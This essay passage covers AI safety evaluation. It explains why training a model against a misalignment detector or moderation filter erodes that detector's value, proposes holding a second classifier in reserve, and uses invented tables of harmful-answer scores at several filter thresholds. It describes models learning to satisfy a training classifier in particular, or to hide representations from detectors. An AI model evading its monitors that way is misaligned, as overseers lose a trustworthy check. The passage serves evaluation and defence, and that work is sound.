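A classifier used in training becomes less informative about the model it trained. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) explains why with an example about alignment, meaning that a model has the goals its developers intended. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a developer who picks methods at random and discards every model that fails will end up with an aligned one half the time.

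Suppose the developer instead penalizes models during training for failing the test, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. Nearly every model will then pass, but only about 10% of them will be aligned, so the test will no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones.

MacDermott concludes that using such a detector for training is "doomed", which is too strong for moderation filters, given the results from Lee and colleagues and from Hollinsworth and colleagues. In his example, he assumes that evading the test is easier than becoming aligned, which isn't always true. He also assumes that the training methods succeed or fail independently, as one reply to his post points out. Another post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some signals are better used in training and others better held in reserve. That seems right for filters,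 and a provider with two good classifiers can train on one and hold the other in reserve.

The reserved classifier should have different weaknesses from the one used in training. In the recipe example, a second classifier that catches 80% of both kinds of recipe still catches 80% after three rounds. One that also misses 60% of the hinted recipes gets worse along with the original filter. Different training data and a different underlying model make shared weaknesses less likely, but people still need to label a sample.

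Comparing how often the training classifier and the reserved one flag answers before and after training can show whether the model has learned to satisfy only the first. Suppose both flag 10% of the answers to a fixed set of risky prompts before training. If both flag 2% afterwards, the answers have probably become safer. If the training classifier flags 1% and the reserved one 7%, the model has more likely learned to satisfy the training classifier in particular, and people should read the answers on which the two disagree.

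A reserved classifier also becomes less useful as an independent check with repeated use. A developer who trains fifty versions of a model and releases the one it flags least is selecting for the classifier's mistakes, though much more weakly than training would. If the developer adds its flags to the next training set, the classifier is no longer independent at all, and the developer needs a new one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses the researcher Neel Nanda's partial remedy of keeping the training detector fixed and building a new one after training. He is more worried about retraining the detector every few steps, because the model may then learn internal representations that no simple detector can read.

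Operators usually can't see how a provider trained its model, but they can use another company's classifier for their tests, especially if the provider's own filter might have supplied the training signal. Ball and Haupt leave open what happens when a model trained with one classifier runs behind another, which is another reason to retest after replacing a filter.

### Testing every threshold on offer

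A provider trains a model once, but operators may run it at many thresholds. Here is an invented example of what 100 dangerous requests might produce with the same filter and three versions of the model:

| Version | Harmful answers shown at 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 | With blocking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Trained to score below 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Trained to avoid scores near 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 45 |

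The untrained model writes 100 harmful answers, of which the filter scores 10 at 0.2, 20 at 0.6 and 70 at 0.9. Training the model to pass the filter turns the 70 most obvious answers into refusals but lowers the 20 at 0.6 to 0.45. Training it to keep scores away from the threshold leaves 5 harmful answers at 0.05 and 40 at 0.95, and the rest become refusals.

A test at a threshold of 0.3 would find no difference between the untrained model and the one trained to pass the filter. At 0.5, users see three times as many harmful answers from the model trained to pass as from the untrained one, but with blocking off they see fewer than a third as many. The model trained to avoid the threshold is the safest of the three with any of these filters on, but not with blocking off. A provider that tested only its default threshold could therefore recommend the wrong model to many of its customers.

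Providers should measure Usefulness and Harmful Exposure at every level they offer, including annotate mode and no filter, and repeat the measurements after each round of training. An operator needs to test only the levels it might use, plus the unfiltered model if the service fails open. The test should include prompts that weren't used in training, and people or a classifier reserved for evaluation should judge the answers.
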